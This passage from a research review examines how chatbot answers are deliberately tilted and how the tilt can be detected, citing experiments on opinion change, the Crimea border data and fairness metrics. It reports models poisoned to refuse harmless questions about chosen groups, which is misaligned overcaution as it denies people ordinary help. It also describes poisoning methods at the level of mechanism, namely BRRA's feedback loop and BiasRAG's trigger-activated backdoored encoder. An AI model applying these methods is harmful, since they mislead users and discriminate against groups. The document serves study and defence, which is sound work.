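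These shifts are striking because the same page also showed the other side's case, whereas a chatbot's user usually sees only the answer and perhaps a few links. On the other hand, the participants saw a picture of a search page about a subject they hadn't chosen, with invented web addresses and no links to click. Someone worried about their own child's milk might read further.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans each converse with a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants asked about obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They mostly used the chatbot to look up information. Of their opening questions, 81% asked what the subject was, and only about 6% of participants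 asked for the chatbot's opinion.

The slanted chatbots moved opinions in five of eight comparisons with the neutral one, including some in which the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's politics. For example, Democrats who had used the conservative chatbot moved toward the conservative position on a conservative-backed subject. Of the three comparisons without a clear effect, one involved Republicans who already agreed with the conservative chatbot. In the other two, the neutral chatbot also moved people in the liberal direction, despite having no instructions to lean, which left little difference between its effect and the liberal chatbot's.

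In another task, the same people divided a city's spare money among four services and discussed their plan with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These changes are large, but about half the participants asked the chatbot what it would do, so the task was closer to taking advice than to looking up information.

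The budget conversations also offer some evidence on Wu and Saxena's doubt that framing by itself changes beliefs. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the three versions of the chatbot used. The versions differed in emphasis, with the conservative one returning more often to security and safety. This suggests that a tilted answer can persuade without unusual rhetoric, though it isn't a clean test of framing because the chatbots also favored different budgets.

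### Writing with a slanted assistant

Slant can also reach people through text that a writing tool suggests. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions argued for one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

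*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people by several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. In one experiment, people wrote about standardized tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases favoring them. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

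Another group read the assistant's arguments as a plain list before writing, which had a weaker effect. Reading a chatbot's answer is more like reading a list than like writing with the assistant, so the half-point figure probably overstates the effect of a tilted answer.

The other experiment fixed the main weakness of the *Topic-FlipRAG* test by measuring people's opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics included the death penalty and fracking, on which many people already have firm views. Participants' views still shifted toward the assistant's side, while the control group's views didn't change.

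Dividing each shift by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison. The *Topic-FlipRAG* students differed by 16% to 17% of the scale, the writers in the standardized-testing experiment by almost 12%, and the readers of search summaries by about 8%. The smallest study reported the largest effect, so there is reason to expect a smaller effect in a larger replication. But the tasks also differed, and three rounds of questions give more exposure than one short summary.

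### Who notices, and whether warnings help

In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would say the same of a neutral chatbot. Those who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as those who didn't, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons. The researchers suggest education as a remedy, but they only asked people to rate their own knowledge and did not test whether teaching them would help.

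Most users of the slanted writing assistant thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in people's views, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". The researchers wonder whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion to work, but they haven't tested this yet.

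Trust seems to matter more than awareness. Xu and colleagues found that summaries generally influenced people more if they trusted AI, and that summaries of benefits influenced people more if they knew little about the subject. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. People who receive tilted answers may therefore be easier to sway than the average experiment participant. Data voids make this worse because readers often know little about subjects with few reliable pages.

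Across 27 countries, 9% of people use chatbots for news. A little under half of them say they always or often click through to the original source, and they are more likely than search engine users to do so to verify a claim. Checking the source helps against an invented quotation, but much less against one-sided poisoning, where the linked claim is accurate.

### From a planted page to a changed opinion

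Multiplying the exposure estimate by the opinion shifts found in the experiments wouldn't reliably show the overall effect on people's views. The estimate includes any answer that cites a Russian source, even one that warns about the source, while the experimenters built answers to favor one side. All the experimenters measured opinions soon after exposure, so nobody knows whether the shifts last a week or whether repeated exposure adds to them.

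No published study appears to have traced a poisoned source through a public chatbot to a changed opinion outside the laboratory. *Topic-FlipRAG* tests every step from source to opinion, but in a service its researchers built and poisoned. To run a field study, researchers would need to know which users received an answer that relied on the planted page, what similar users received without it, and what both groups believed before and afterwards. Only the chatbot companies have the first two kinds of information, and Maristany de las Casas says outsiders can't tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale because their access to data is limited. A company could run the test without misleading anyone further by removing a known campaign's pages from the search results of a random half of its users and surveying both halves.

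## How deliberate tilt differs from ordinary data bias and unfairness

Someone who asks a chatbot for a map of Europe and gets one with Crimea in Russia's color can't tell why. The chatbot may have used data that nobody meant to slant. A government may have shaped what people published, or an attacker may have planted pages for chatbots to find. All three influences exist for Crimea, and they call for different responses.

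Dobrovolsky's *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian* is by the engineer who got such maps from three chatbots. He also searched C4, a collection of web text that Google built and many developers have used for training. Of the 34.1 million documents that mentioned Crimea, almost 900,000 (2.6%) gave it a Russian address. State media and their proxies supplied at most 5% of these. The rest came from hotels, bank directories, university registers, weather forecasts and similar pages. (The Ukrainian name, "Autonomous Republic of Crimea", contains the Russian one, so the count depends on how well his software told them apart.)

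A hotel owner in Simferopol who writes "Russian Federation" under the street name wants guests to find the hotel. This is about as close to unplanned bias as data about Crimea gets, though the address still reflects politics, because Russia has run the peninsula since 2014.

State-coordinated media fall between deliberate tilt and ordinary data bias. A government plans the slant for newspaper readers, and models pick it up in training, as Waight and colleagues showed for China. The slant can consist of accurate facts. Li and colleagues found that Russian state-controlled outlets covered the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Crimea to Russia, through technical specifications and construction milestones, while Ukrainian outlets described it as leading to "illegally-annexed" territory. Laws can have a similar effect. In 2019 Apple changed how its maps showed Crimea to users inside Russia, saying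 it was complying with a local law (Fortune, 2019).

An attacker targets the AI system itself, as the Social Design Agency planned to do with altered copies of Wikipedia. Nobody has shown that such a campaign produced the Crimea maps.

| Cause | What people intended | Example | After a developer corrects the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned data | Something unrelated to AI or persuasion | A hotel's address | The correction usually lasts |
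| Institutions | To persuade readers or obey a law | Scripted news, Apple's map in Russia | Similar material keeps arriving, but nobody redesigns it to defeat the correction |
| Attacker | To change AI answers | Altered copies of Wikipedia | The attacker tries new sites, wording or subjects |

### How a map database put Crimea in Russia

A chatbot that draws a map usually writes a short program that loads a file of borders. That file determines Crimea's color, regardless of what the model learned in training. The file is often from Natural Earth, a map database that lists Crimea under Russian sovereignty. Dobrovolsky found Ukraine's international code for the region in the line next to that listing.

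The label follows a published rule, which produces a set of borders that no single government would have chosen. Natural Earth's *Disputed boundaries policy* commits the project to showing "who actually controls the situation on the ground", not who has the legal right to it. The project adopted the rule at its launch in 2009, five years before Russia annexed Crimea. The rule also makes Somaliland a sovereign state on the map, although few governments recognize it. *How to move Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in maps with R* (Heiss, 2025) quotes a version of the policy that shows Taiwan as separate from China and Palestine as part of Israel.

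This is good evidence against Lautman's view that the label was part of a deliberate Russian campaign. Russia caused the label by seizing the peninsula and did not need to tamper with a database.

The rule is still open to criticism. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) recounts that the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014 and found that the referendum held in Crimea had no validity. Sovereignty is a legal matter, so it is odd to record military control in a field with that name. Natural Earth also marks such borders as disputed, but a map that fills each country with one color doesn't show the dispute.

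Natural Earth has offered alternative borders since December 2021, and users can now download files for 31 national viewpoints, including Ukraine's. Few people who copy a map into a program will look for them. zverok (2024), in *The problem of county borders in Natural Earth dataset*, notes that many software libraries don't mention the choice, so Crimea has appeared on maps as part of Russia by default since 2017. Heiss found that the ready-made alternatives existed only for the most detailed maps. To fix a simpler world map, he had to write code that cut Crimea out of Russia and joined it to Ukraine.

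According to Dobrovolsky, programmers download the four most popular packages that use this data more than 20 million times a week. He gave two coding tools, Lovable and Claude Code, a neutral request for a dashboard, and both counted Crimea's population as Russian. Apache Superset, a free program for making charts, inherited the same default border in April 2024. Its maintainers hadn't intended this, and zverok reports that they corrected it in the next release after users complained.

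A chatbot's written answer can depend on whether it retrieves documents. In a test in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o-mini favored Russia's claim to Crimea when it answered from memory, but switched to Ukraine's when it retrieved documents, most of which favored Ukraine. A user could therefore get one answer from the model's weights, another from retrieval and a third from a border file, and correcting one would not change the other two.

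### Measures of fairness between groups

Researchers have studied unfair AI for much longer than they have studied tilted narratives, and they have precise measures for it. Most of these measures apply to decisions about people. Suppose software screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
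| Unqualified applicants selected | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| All applicants selected | 52% | 31% |

Demographic parity requires the software to select the same share of each group. If *h* = 1 means that the software selects someone, the gap between the groups is

$$\Delta_{DP}=\left|P(h=1\mid A)-P(h=1\mid B)\right|$$

which is 21 percentage points here. Equalized odds requires equal selection rates among the qualified and equal selection rates among the unqualified. The software meets this standard perfectly, since both groups have rates of 80% and 10%.

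The two standards conflict because the groups contain different shares of qualified people. To reach demographic parity by raising group B's total to 52, the software would have to select 21 more people from that group. Only 6 of its qualified applicants remain unselected, so at least 15 of the additions would be unqualified, and the selection rate for group B's unqualified applicants would rise from 10% to at least 31%.

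Demographic parity and equalized odds don't work for a narrative because they compare decisions about people, such as applicants, and an answer about the minimum wage is not such a decision. Equalized odds also needs a correct outcome to compare each decision with. Suppose 100 men and 100 women ask a chatbot about the minimum wage and all 200 get an answer against raising it. The demographic parity gap is zero because the chatbot treated both groups alike, but the stance score is −1.

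Suppose another chatbot gives balanced answers but refuses 30% of the women's questions and none of the men's. The gap between the groups is 30 points, but the stance score is zero because it excludes refusals. A developer who used only one of these measures would miss one of these problems.

### Attacks on fairness

Some attackers do target groups. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on RAG by the attacker's goal: wrong answers, private data or unequal treatment of groups. Attacks of the last kind are older than chatbots. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) cites three studies from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers poisoned the training data of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject". They used the slope of the training error to find which false records would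 do the most harm. These records severely damaged even classifiers that developers had trained to be fair.

The Bias Retrieval and Reward Attack (BRRA) applies this aim to retrieval. The attacker adds plausible but biased documents to the database, using a scoring system that rewards several goals at once, and adjusts them to rank highly. A neutral question about victims of domestic violence might then retrieve mainly documents about women, and the answer would reinforce a stereotype. No single document has to be false, so this version is very close to one-sided poisoning.

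BRRA also has a feedback loop, in which the attacker turns the system's biased answers into new documents and adds them to the database. Suppose a topic has 36 ordinary documents and the attacker adds 4, a poisoning share of 10%. If each round of answers supplies 4 more, the share reaches 25% after two rounds. Tran and colleagues describe BRRA as largely a black-box attack, meaning the attacker doesn't need to know how the system works inside.

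BiasRAG requires much more access. *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack on developers who assemble a system from free parts. The attacker first publishes a query encoder, the software that turns a question into an embedding. The encoder works normally unless a question both concerns the target group and contains a hidden trigger, in which case it places the question close to stereotypes about that group. Once developers have adopted the encoder, the attacker gets poisoned documents into the database, and the system retrieves them for those questions.

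In the main tests, the researchers measured how many more answers contained a word from a list of biased terms than a clean system's answers did:

| Question | Increase when writing text | Increase when answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| About the target group, with the trigger | 90% | 75% |
| About other groups, with the trigger | 7% | 13% |
| About the target group, without the trigger | 22% | 15% |

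The increase was between 83% and 89% when Jewish people were the target, depending on the kind of abuse. It was between 68% and 78% for women, older people and African Americans. A list of words is a crude measure because an answer that mentions a stereotype to reject it also counts.

Bagwe and colleagues intended the system to pass fairness checks when the trigger is absent, but a 22% increase without the trigger is large enough for a careful check to find. The attack also lowered question-answering accuracy from 79% to 71%. Rewriting questions and filtering the data didn't lower the attack's success rate, and removing text that a language model scores as improbable lowered it only from 59% to 57%. But even before these defenses were applied, the attack in that test was much weaker than the version with the 90% result.

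A model can also treat groups unequally by refusing to answer questions about some of them. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, exploited the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. They added examples in which the model politely refuses harmless questions about a chosen group but answers the same questions about other groups. The model learned to refuse based on which group a question was about. The attacker can publish the result as an adapter, a small file that developers add to a model to customize it.

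With 1% of the data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian and very few from anyone else. A CV-screening tool rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University, but only 2% when the same CVs named other universities. Across nine other uses, refusals reached 40%, and the demographic parity gap was about 38 points. Demographic parity is a suitable measure here because these are decisions about groups.

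A narrower target required even less poisoned data. When the researchers poisoned 0.2% of the data so that Llama models would refuse questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, the models refused 73% to 76% of those questions. This fairness attack is also a directional bias attack, because voters who asked about both parties would often learn only about the other party's policy, even though every answer they received could be accurate and balanced.

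### Why small groups are more exposed

These experiments tested particular attacks on particular systems, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert asked what results an attacker could force no matter how a classifier is trained. In their model, the attacker can replace a randomly chosen fraction *α* of the training records with anything, and knows all the other data and the training method.

They proved that in some situations no method can guarantee the best available combination of accuracy and fairness, even with unlimited data. Extra data doesn't help because the attacker controls the same fraction of it. If *P₀* is the smaller group's share of the population, the unfairness an attacker can force grows roughly in proportion to

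$$\frac{\alpha}{P_0}$$

so halving the size of the group doubles its exposure. The proof covers methods that clean the data beforehand, change the training or adjust the decisions afterwards.

In an invented example, a company has records of 10,000 real applicants, 200 of them from a minority, and half of each group is qualified. Its software is designed to select every qualified applicant and nobody else, but it must select the same share of each group. With unaltered data, it selects 50% of each.

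An attacker now adds 100 records of qualified minority applicants who don't exist, about 1% of the data. The minority appears to have 300 members, 200 of them qualified. To keep its selection rate at 50%, the software can select only 150 of those 200. If it can't tell real people from invented ones, it selects about 75 of the 100 real qualified applicants. That is 37.5% of the real minority, compared with 50% of everyone else. If the smaller group had contained 5,000 people, the same 100 records would have created a gap of about one point.

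The attacker's records were all favorable to the minority, and the harm came from the fairness rule. Without the rule, the software would have kept selecting every qualified applicant.

Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that an attacker can sometimes leave accuracy as high as possible while making the classifier very unfair. A company that monitored only accuracy might not notice the unfairness for years, especially if privacy rules kept it from recording which groups people belong to.

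*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) reached more optimistic results than earlier work by letting the classifier make some decisions at random. Under demographic parity, an attacker who controls a share *α* of the data can then reduce accuracy only in proportion to *α*. A classifier can't do better than this even without a fairness rule. For other standards, including equalized odds, the loss is proportional to *α* or its square root, or is constant, depending on the standard. If *α* is 1%, its square root is 10%, while a constant loss doesn't shrink as *α* falls.

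These theorems cover classifiers that answer yes or no, not chatbots that write paragraphs, but the same arithmetic applies to chatbots. A small group in a training set resembles a data void on the web, because in both a few false entries make up a large share of the available data.

### Whether methods against bias also stop attacks

A 2020 result by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, cited by Konstantinov and Lampert, gives some support to the hope that correcting ordinary bias also protects against attackers. It shows that fairness rules can cancel out the effects of corrupted data, but it depends on assumptions about the kind of bias present. For instance, if prejudiced reviewers reject qualified people from one group at random, a rule that restores equal rates can undo much of the damage, but an attacker has no reason to corrupt the data in the way the rule assumes.

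Adding good sources on a neglected subject helps against both ordinary bias and deliberate tilt, since it fills a gap in the data and reduces the attacker's share of the sources. Cleaning the sources is less dependable. *No Free Lunch* (2024) reports that retrieval can make a model less fair even when the documents are clean, so a developer can remove every objectionable page and still get unfair answers.

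An attacker can exploit other methods. *Towards Fair RAG* (2024) tests retrieval that shares exposure more equally among documents, and finds that the answers then credit their sources more evenly. This is a sensible aim when publishers are honest. But if a system gives every website on a topic an equal chance to appear, and there are 10 honest sites, an attacker who registers 30 more gets 75% of the exposure. A rule that gives each side of a debate equal space has a similar weakness if the attacker can make a settled question look like a debate.

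Natural bias doesn't come from exploiting rules in this way. It does change over time. Dobrovolsky found that the Russian name "Republic of Crimea" was absent from academic records before 2014 and as common as the Ukrainian name by 2021. But scholars didn't adopt the Russian name to get around a correction. A developer can measure such a bias, correct for it and check again in a year, whereas an attacker could use that year to find out what the correction misses.

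### When intent matters

A bad answer does the same harm to the person who receives it whether the bias behind it was deliberate or accidental. A South Asian patient whose medical question goes unanswered is served just as badly if a developer's safety training was clumsy as if an attacker poisoned the chatbot. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, an opinion article about deliberate bias, argues that "motivation may be beside the point" because any bias is a flaw that needs fixing.

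The article also explains why intent is hard to prove. An attacker doesn't have to create biased data, because plenty already exists. Someone could knowingly supply a dataset with a well-known slant, wait for others to train on it, and later claim not to have noticed the slant. The file would be identical to one shared carelessly, so only evidence about the supplier, such as leaked plans or payments, could distinguish the two cases.

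Developers therefore shouldn't wait for proof of intent before they correct an answer. Superset's maintainers fixed their map without settling why Natural Earth had drawn it that way. Intent matters more when developers decide what to do after the correction. If an attacker poisoned an adapter, the developer should check everything else from the same supplier, expect another attempt, and perhaps keep the details of the fix private. If the bias came from an honest mistake, the developer can tell the supplier and publish the correction for others to use.

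Mistaking ordinary bias for deliberate tilt, or the reverse, leads to the wrong fix. A developer who took the Crimea label for pure propaganda might block Russian state media, but at least 95% of the pages that Dobrovolsky counted would remain. If the developer instead mistook a campaign for an accident, they would correct one answer, and the campaign could still change others.

Dobrovolsky wants map projects, academic publishers and AI companies to follow international law on borders, regardless of intent. This would settle the case of Crimea, where the UN resolution is clear, but it is harder to apply elsewhere. Natural Earth objects that laws vary from country to country and that international law binds states only loosely. Apple was also following a law when it changed its map for users in Russia.

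## Detecting deliberate tilt and tracing it to its sources

An investigator who suspects an attack has to establish that the answers lean, that altered sources made them lean, and that someone altered the sources for this purpose. The investigator can be sure of one and know nothing about the next. For example, maps that show Crimea as Russian clearly lean, and Dobrovolsky traced them to a border file, but the file follows a rule that is older than the annexation.

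| What to establish | Evidence needed | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The answers lean | Scores from many answers, with a reference to compare them to | Judging from one striking answer |
| Altered sources caused the lean | Answers with and without those sources | Treating a citation as proof |
| Someone intended it | Plans, payments, instructions, hidden control of the sources | Inferring the motive from the slant |

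### Why one answer seldom reveals an attack

Suppose a chatbot argues against a higher minimum wage in 30% of its answers when its sources are clean and in 50% when they are poisoned. An investigator who thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack then gets one answer that argues against the increase. Such an answer is 5/3 times as likely with an attack as without one, so the estimated chance of an attack rises from 1% to just under 1.7%. Reading the answer more closely doesn't help much, because in one-sided poisoning every claim may be true.

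If an AI answer repeats an invented claim that only one network has published, that is stronger evidence that the network influenced the answer, because an honest source is unlikely to have supplied the claim. On ordinary contested questions, a single answer is weaker evidence, so the investigator needs many.

### How many answers it takes

The number depends on how much the stance labels vary. If 32% of answers are for (+1), 32% against (−1) and 36% neutral (0), their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.8. The 95% margin of error for the average of 210 answers is then

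$$1.96\times\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{210}}\approx 0.11$$

which is close to the intervals that Yang and colleagues found for their 210 questions by resampling topics. A score of +0.10 from a test of this size is therefore compatible with no lean at all.

Comparing two sets of answers takes more data because both averages are uncertain. Testers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift that really exists. To detect a shift of size *δ* between two independent sets, each set needs

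$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

answers, where *σ* is the standard deviation. With *σ* = 0.8:

| Shift to detect | Answers needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | about 80 |
| 0.20 | about 250 |
| 0.10 | about 1,000 |
| 0.05 | about 4,000 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers. An attack as strong as the strongest one in Yang and colleagues' experiment would show up within a hundred answers, but an attacker who settles for a shift of 0.05 could escape most published audits.

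Asking the same questions both times requires far fewer answers, because differences between questions cancel out. Yang and colleagues put their questions to two unattacked versions of a system, and the 95% interval for the difference in stance was −0.077 to +0.092, a margin of about 0.085 on either side. Two independent sets of 210 answers would have given a margin of about 0.15. At that level of variation, detecting a shift of 0.05 would take about 1,200 questions asked twice, or 2,400 answers instead of 8,000.

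A result looks firmer than it is when answers on the same topic are counted as independent, or when many topics are watched and only those that shift are reported. With five questions per topic and a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, the number of answers needed rises from 4,000 to 5,600. A monitor that checks 100 untouched topics at the usual 5% threshold will raise about five false alarms. Dividing the threshold by 100 removes most of them but requires roughly 2.4 times as many answers.

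### Comparisons that isolate a cause

To find what caused a shift in the answers, the investigator has to change one thing, hold the rest constant, and consider what else changed along with it.

Comparing answers with and without retrieval shows how far the retrieved documents as a group move the answers. But honest documents move answers too. In the earlier test on Crimea, retrieval switched GPT-4o-mini from Russia's claim to Ukraine's without any attack. The answers without retrieval aren't a neutral reference, because they come from the model's weights. A campaign old enough to have entered the training data would tilt both sets of answers.

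Comparing answers before and after a database update narrows the search to the material that arrived in that update. On a live chatbot, however, the model or the news may have changed in the same week. Answers on unrelated topics can serve as a control. If answers on the minimum wage move by −0.20 after an update and answers on ten unrelated topics move by −0.05, the part specific to the minimum wage is −0.15. A developer who keeps old copies of the database can rule out both changes by running the old and new copies through the same model on the same day. Honest material that arrived alongside the suspect pages, such as coverage of a new study, can still confound the comparison.

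Asking the same question in several languages can expose a campaign that works mainly in one of them. The comparison alone can't separate a campaign's effect from other differences between languages, such as how often a chatbot refuses to answer, so Waight and colleagues also used text matching and added training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. A stance score that leaves out refusals would compare answers to a few of the Russian questions with answers to most of the English ones.

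### A removal test on five documents

Removing documents gives the most direct evidence of what causes a tilt. Suppose a system retrieves five documents on the minimum wage. A and B are paraphrases of one article that opposes raising it, C is an independent article that also opposes a raise, D supports one, and E is neutral. The investigator collects 400 answers with all five documents and 400 more for each removal. With samples of this size, differences smaller than about 0.11 could be due to chance.

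| Documents removed | Stance score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | |
| A | −0.36 | +0.04 |
| B | −0.37 | +0.03 |
| C | −0.24 | +0.16 |
| D | −0.58 | −0.18 |
| E | −0.43 | −0.03 |
| A and B | −0.08 | +0.32 |

Removing A and B together shows that the pair accounts for most of the lean. Removing either one alone changes little, because the other still makes the same argument. An investigator who stopped after the five single removals would have blamed C, the one independent article.

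Testing every combination of documents is feasible for five documents, which have 31 combinations, but not for twenty, which have over a million. Grouping documents by shared text or publisher and removing one group at a time is more practical.

What the test measures also depends on whether another document replaces the one removed. With no replacement, it measures what the document contributed to this answer. If the next document in the ranking moves up, the test measures what users would get after a deletion, though the replacement could be another page from the same campaign.

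In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) ran removals of this kind with two models, Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2, that answered from five retrieved passages. On questions that needed facts from two documents, removing both did far more damage than removing either one. They measured correct answers rather than stance, but removing one source at a time can understate the sources' influence on either. A list of citations is a poor substitute for a removal test, because in work they cite by Wallat and colleagues, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model hadn't really relied on the document it cited.

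A tester can't delete other people's pages from the live web, but can sometimes block sites from a chatbot's searches. GDI's test of this kind on Claude had only 34 answers in each condition, so it could have reliably detected only a drop of roughly 25 percentage points or more.

### Finding the poisoned texts in a database

An operator with millions of documents needs to know which ones to remove. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) was the first work on this problem, and it starts from wrong answers that users report.

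*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a more accurate system called RAGOrigin. It ranks the documents by closeness to the user's question and feeds them to the model in batches of five. It stops once half of the batches no longer produce the reported wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates. It scores each candidate by averaging three measures: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well its text predicts the question, and how well its text predicts the wrong answer. It then splits the candidates into two groups by score and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

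RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of texts correctly in tests of nine attacks on two standard question sets. ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general tools for finding which text an answer depends on, classified 53% to 76% correctly on one of those sets. Deleting the texts that RAGOrigin flagged cut the attacks' success rates from at least 69% to at most 1%.

These results are impressive, but the system starts only after a user notices a wrong answer, and a tilted answer may contain no errors to report. The system could also easily put a sincere opinion piece against a higher minimum wage in the poisoned group, because the piece would closely match a question about the policy and predict an answer against it. Since the system always splits the candidates in two, it produces a suspect group even when there has been no attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues treat determining whether an attack took place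 as a separate step.

### Signs of coordination among sources

Once a group of pages has turned out to tilt the answers, the investigator can examine where the pages came from.

**Duplicate text** is the easiest sign to find, but paraphrasing defeats software that counts shared runs of words. Embeddings can catch paraphrases, but they also group independent articles on the same subject. Honest publishers routinely copy text too.

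**Shared ownership** leaves traces in domain registrations, servers, page templates and the account codes that sites use for advertising or counting visitors. A shared server is weak evidence, because large hosting firms serve thousands of unrelated customers. It is much stronger evidence if two supposedly rival news sites use the same advertising account.

**Publication bursts** stand out against a topic's usual pace. If a subject that normally gets four new pages a week gets 40 in three days, either something happened or someone is publishing to a plan. The investigator should look for an event that explains the increase and check whether the sites existed before the burst. A publisher can put any date on a page, so the date a web archive first saved it is better evidence.

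**Edit histories** show who changed a page, when, and what else the same account changed. An altered copy of an encyclopedia may have no reliable edit history, but software can find every edited page by comparing the copy with the original as it stood on the day of copying. The Social Design Agency planned to edit 500 articles a month out of 200,000, so someone who read 100 random pages after the first month would have had only a 22% chance of finding an edited one.

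**Citation trails** show how many independent sources a claim has. The investigator follows each page to its stated source, then to that page's source, until the trail ends. In the invented attack on the port, four pages that named group B led back to one post. Some trails are circular, with two sites citing each other and neither offering evidence.

Several signs are stronger evidence than one only if they don't share an innocent explanation. A newspaper chain that sends one article to all its papers will show duplicate text, shared ownership and simultaneous publication. Concealment is stronger evidence, as when one owner runs several sites presented as independent. But dissidents and whistleblowers also have good reasons to hide who they are.

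### Tracing an answer to training data

When a lean persists without retrieval, the investigator has to look in the training data. The ideal test would retrain the model without each document in turn, which is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result instead. For a training document *z* and an answer *q*, the score is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where *L* is the model's prediction penalty and ∇*L*, the gradient, shows how that penalty changes as each weight changes. The matrix *H* corrects for how sharply the penalty curves. The score is high when training on the document would push the weights in the same direction as training on the answer.

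Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the top-scoring texts are the relevant ones. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 twice, once on the full training data and once without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as those naming both Warsaw and Poland. They traced facts that only the fully trained models had learned. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained both names. In models trained on Wikipedia, one leading method mostly returned sentences with only one of the two names, including fragments such as a city and a date. The methods worked better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten were relevant.

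The problem persists in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters in which supporting documents ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Propagandists rely on repetition, which makes a claim harder to trace to its sources. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a tracing method found. As the number of differently worded documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for a method called TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

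Part of the problem is that a document's score averages over all its words, but only a few of them state the fact. The usual training loss also shrinks the signal from words the model already predicts confidently. It multiplies each word's signal by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word, so a word predicted with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its signal. Repetition probably makes this worse, since it makes the model more confident.

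Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring words. Recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They then tested part of this fix on an outside set of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. With the factor removed, deleting TRAK's choices lowered the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% before, so the improved method was finding documents that affected the model's answers. Ordinary keyword search, which takes very little computation, also did well on the invented facts.

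*Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a method that extends this kind of tracing to models with 70 billion parameters, so accuracy now seems a bigger obstacle than model size. None of these studies traced a political lean, which is probably harder to trace than a fact. A fact may depend on a handful of sentences, whereas a lean can come from thousands of articles that each contribute very little. Even for facts, removing the supporting sentences lowered the accuracy of Sindlinger and colleagues' models by less than four percentage points, because the models could often reach the right answer from other text. For a lean, testing a whole suspected group of documents makes more sense than ranking them one by one.

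### What outside auditors can't control

Only a developer can run most of these tests, because only the developer has the weights, the training data and the search logs. An outsider sees a chatbot's answers and perhaps its links, and both vary depending on who is asking.

Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly chosen political identity before asking their question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adapted its position to every kind of user. Claude gave an opinion to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else. Two people could therefore get opposite answers from the same chatbot even if nobody had altered its sources.

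Stored notes about a user also change which sources a chatbot cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran 3,000 trials with six models on the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the search results identical. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. An auditor using a fresh account may therefore see different citations from those long-time users see.

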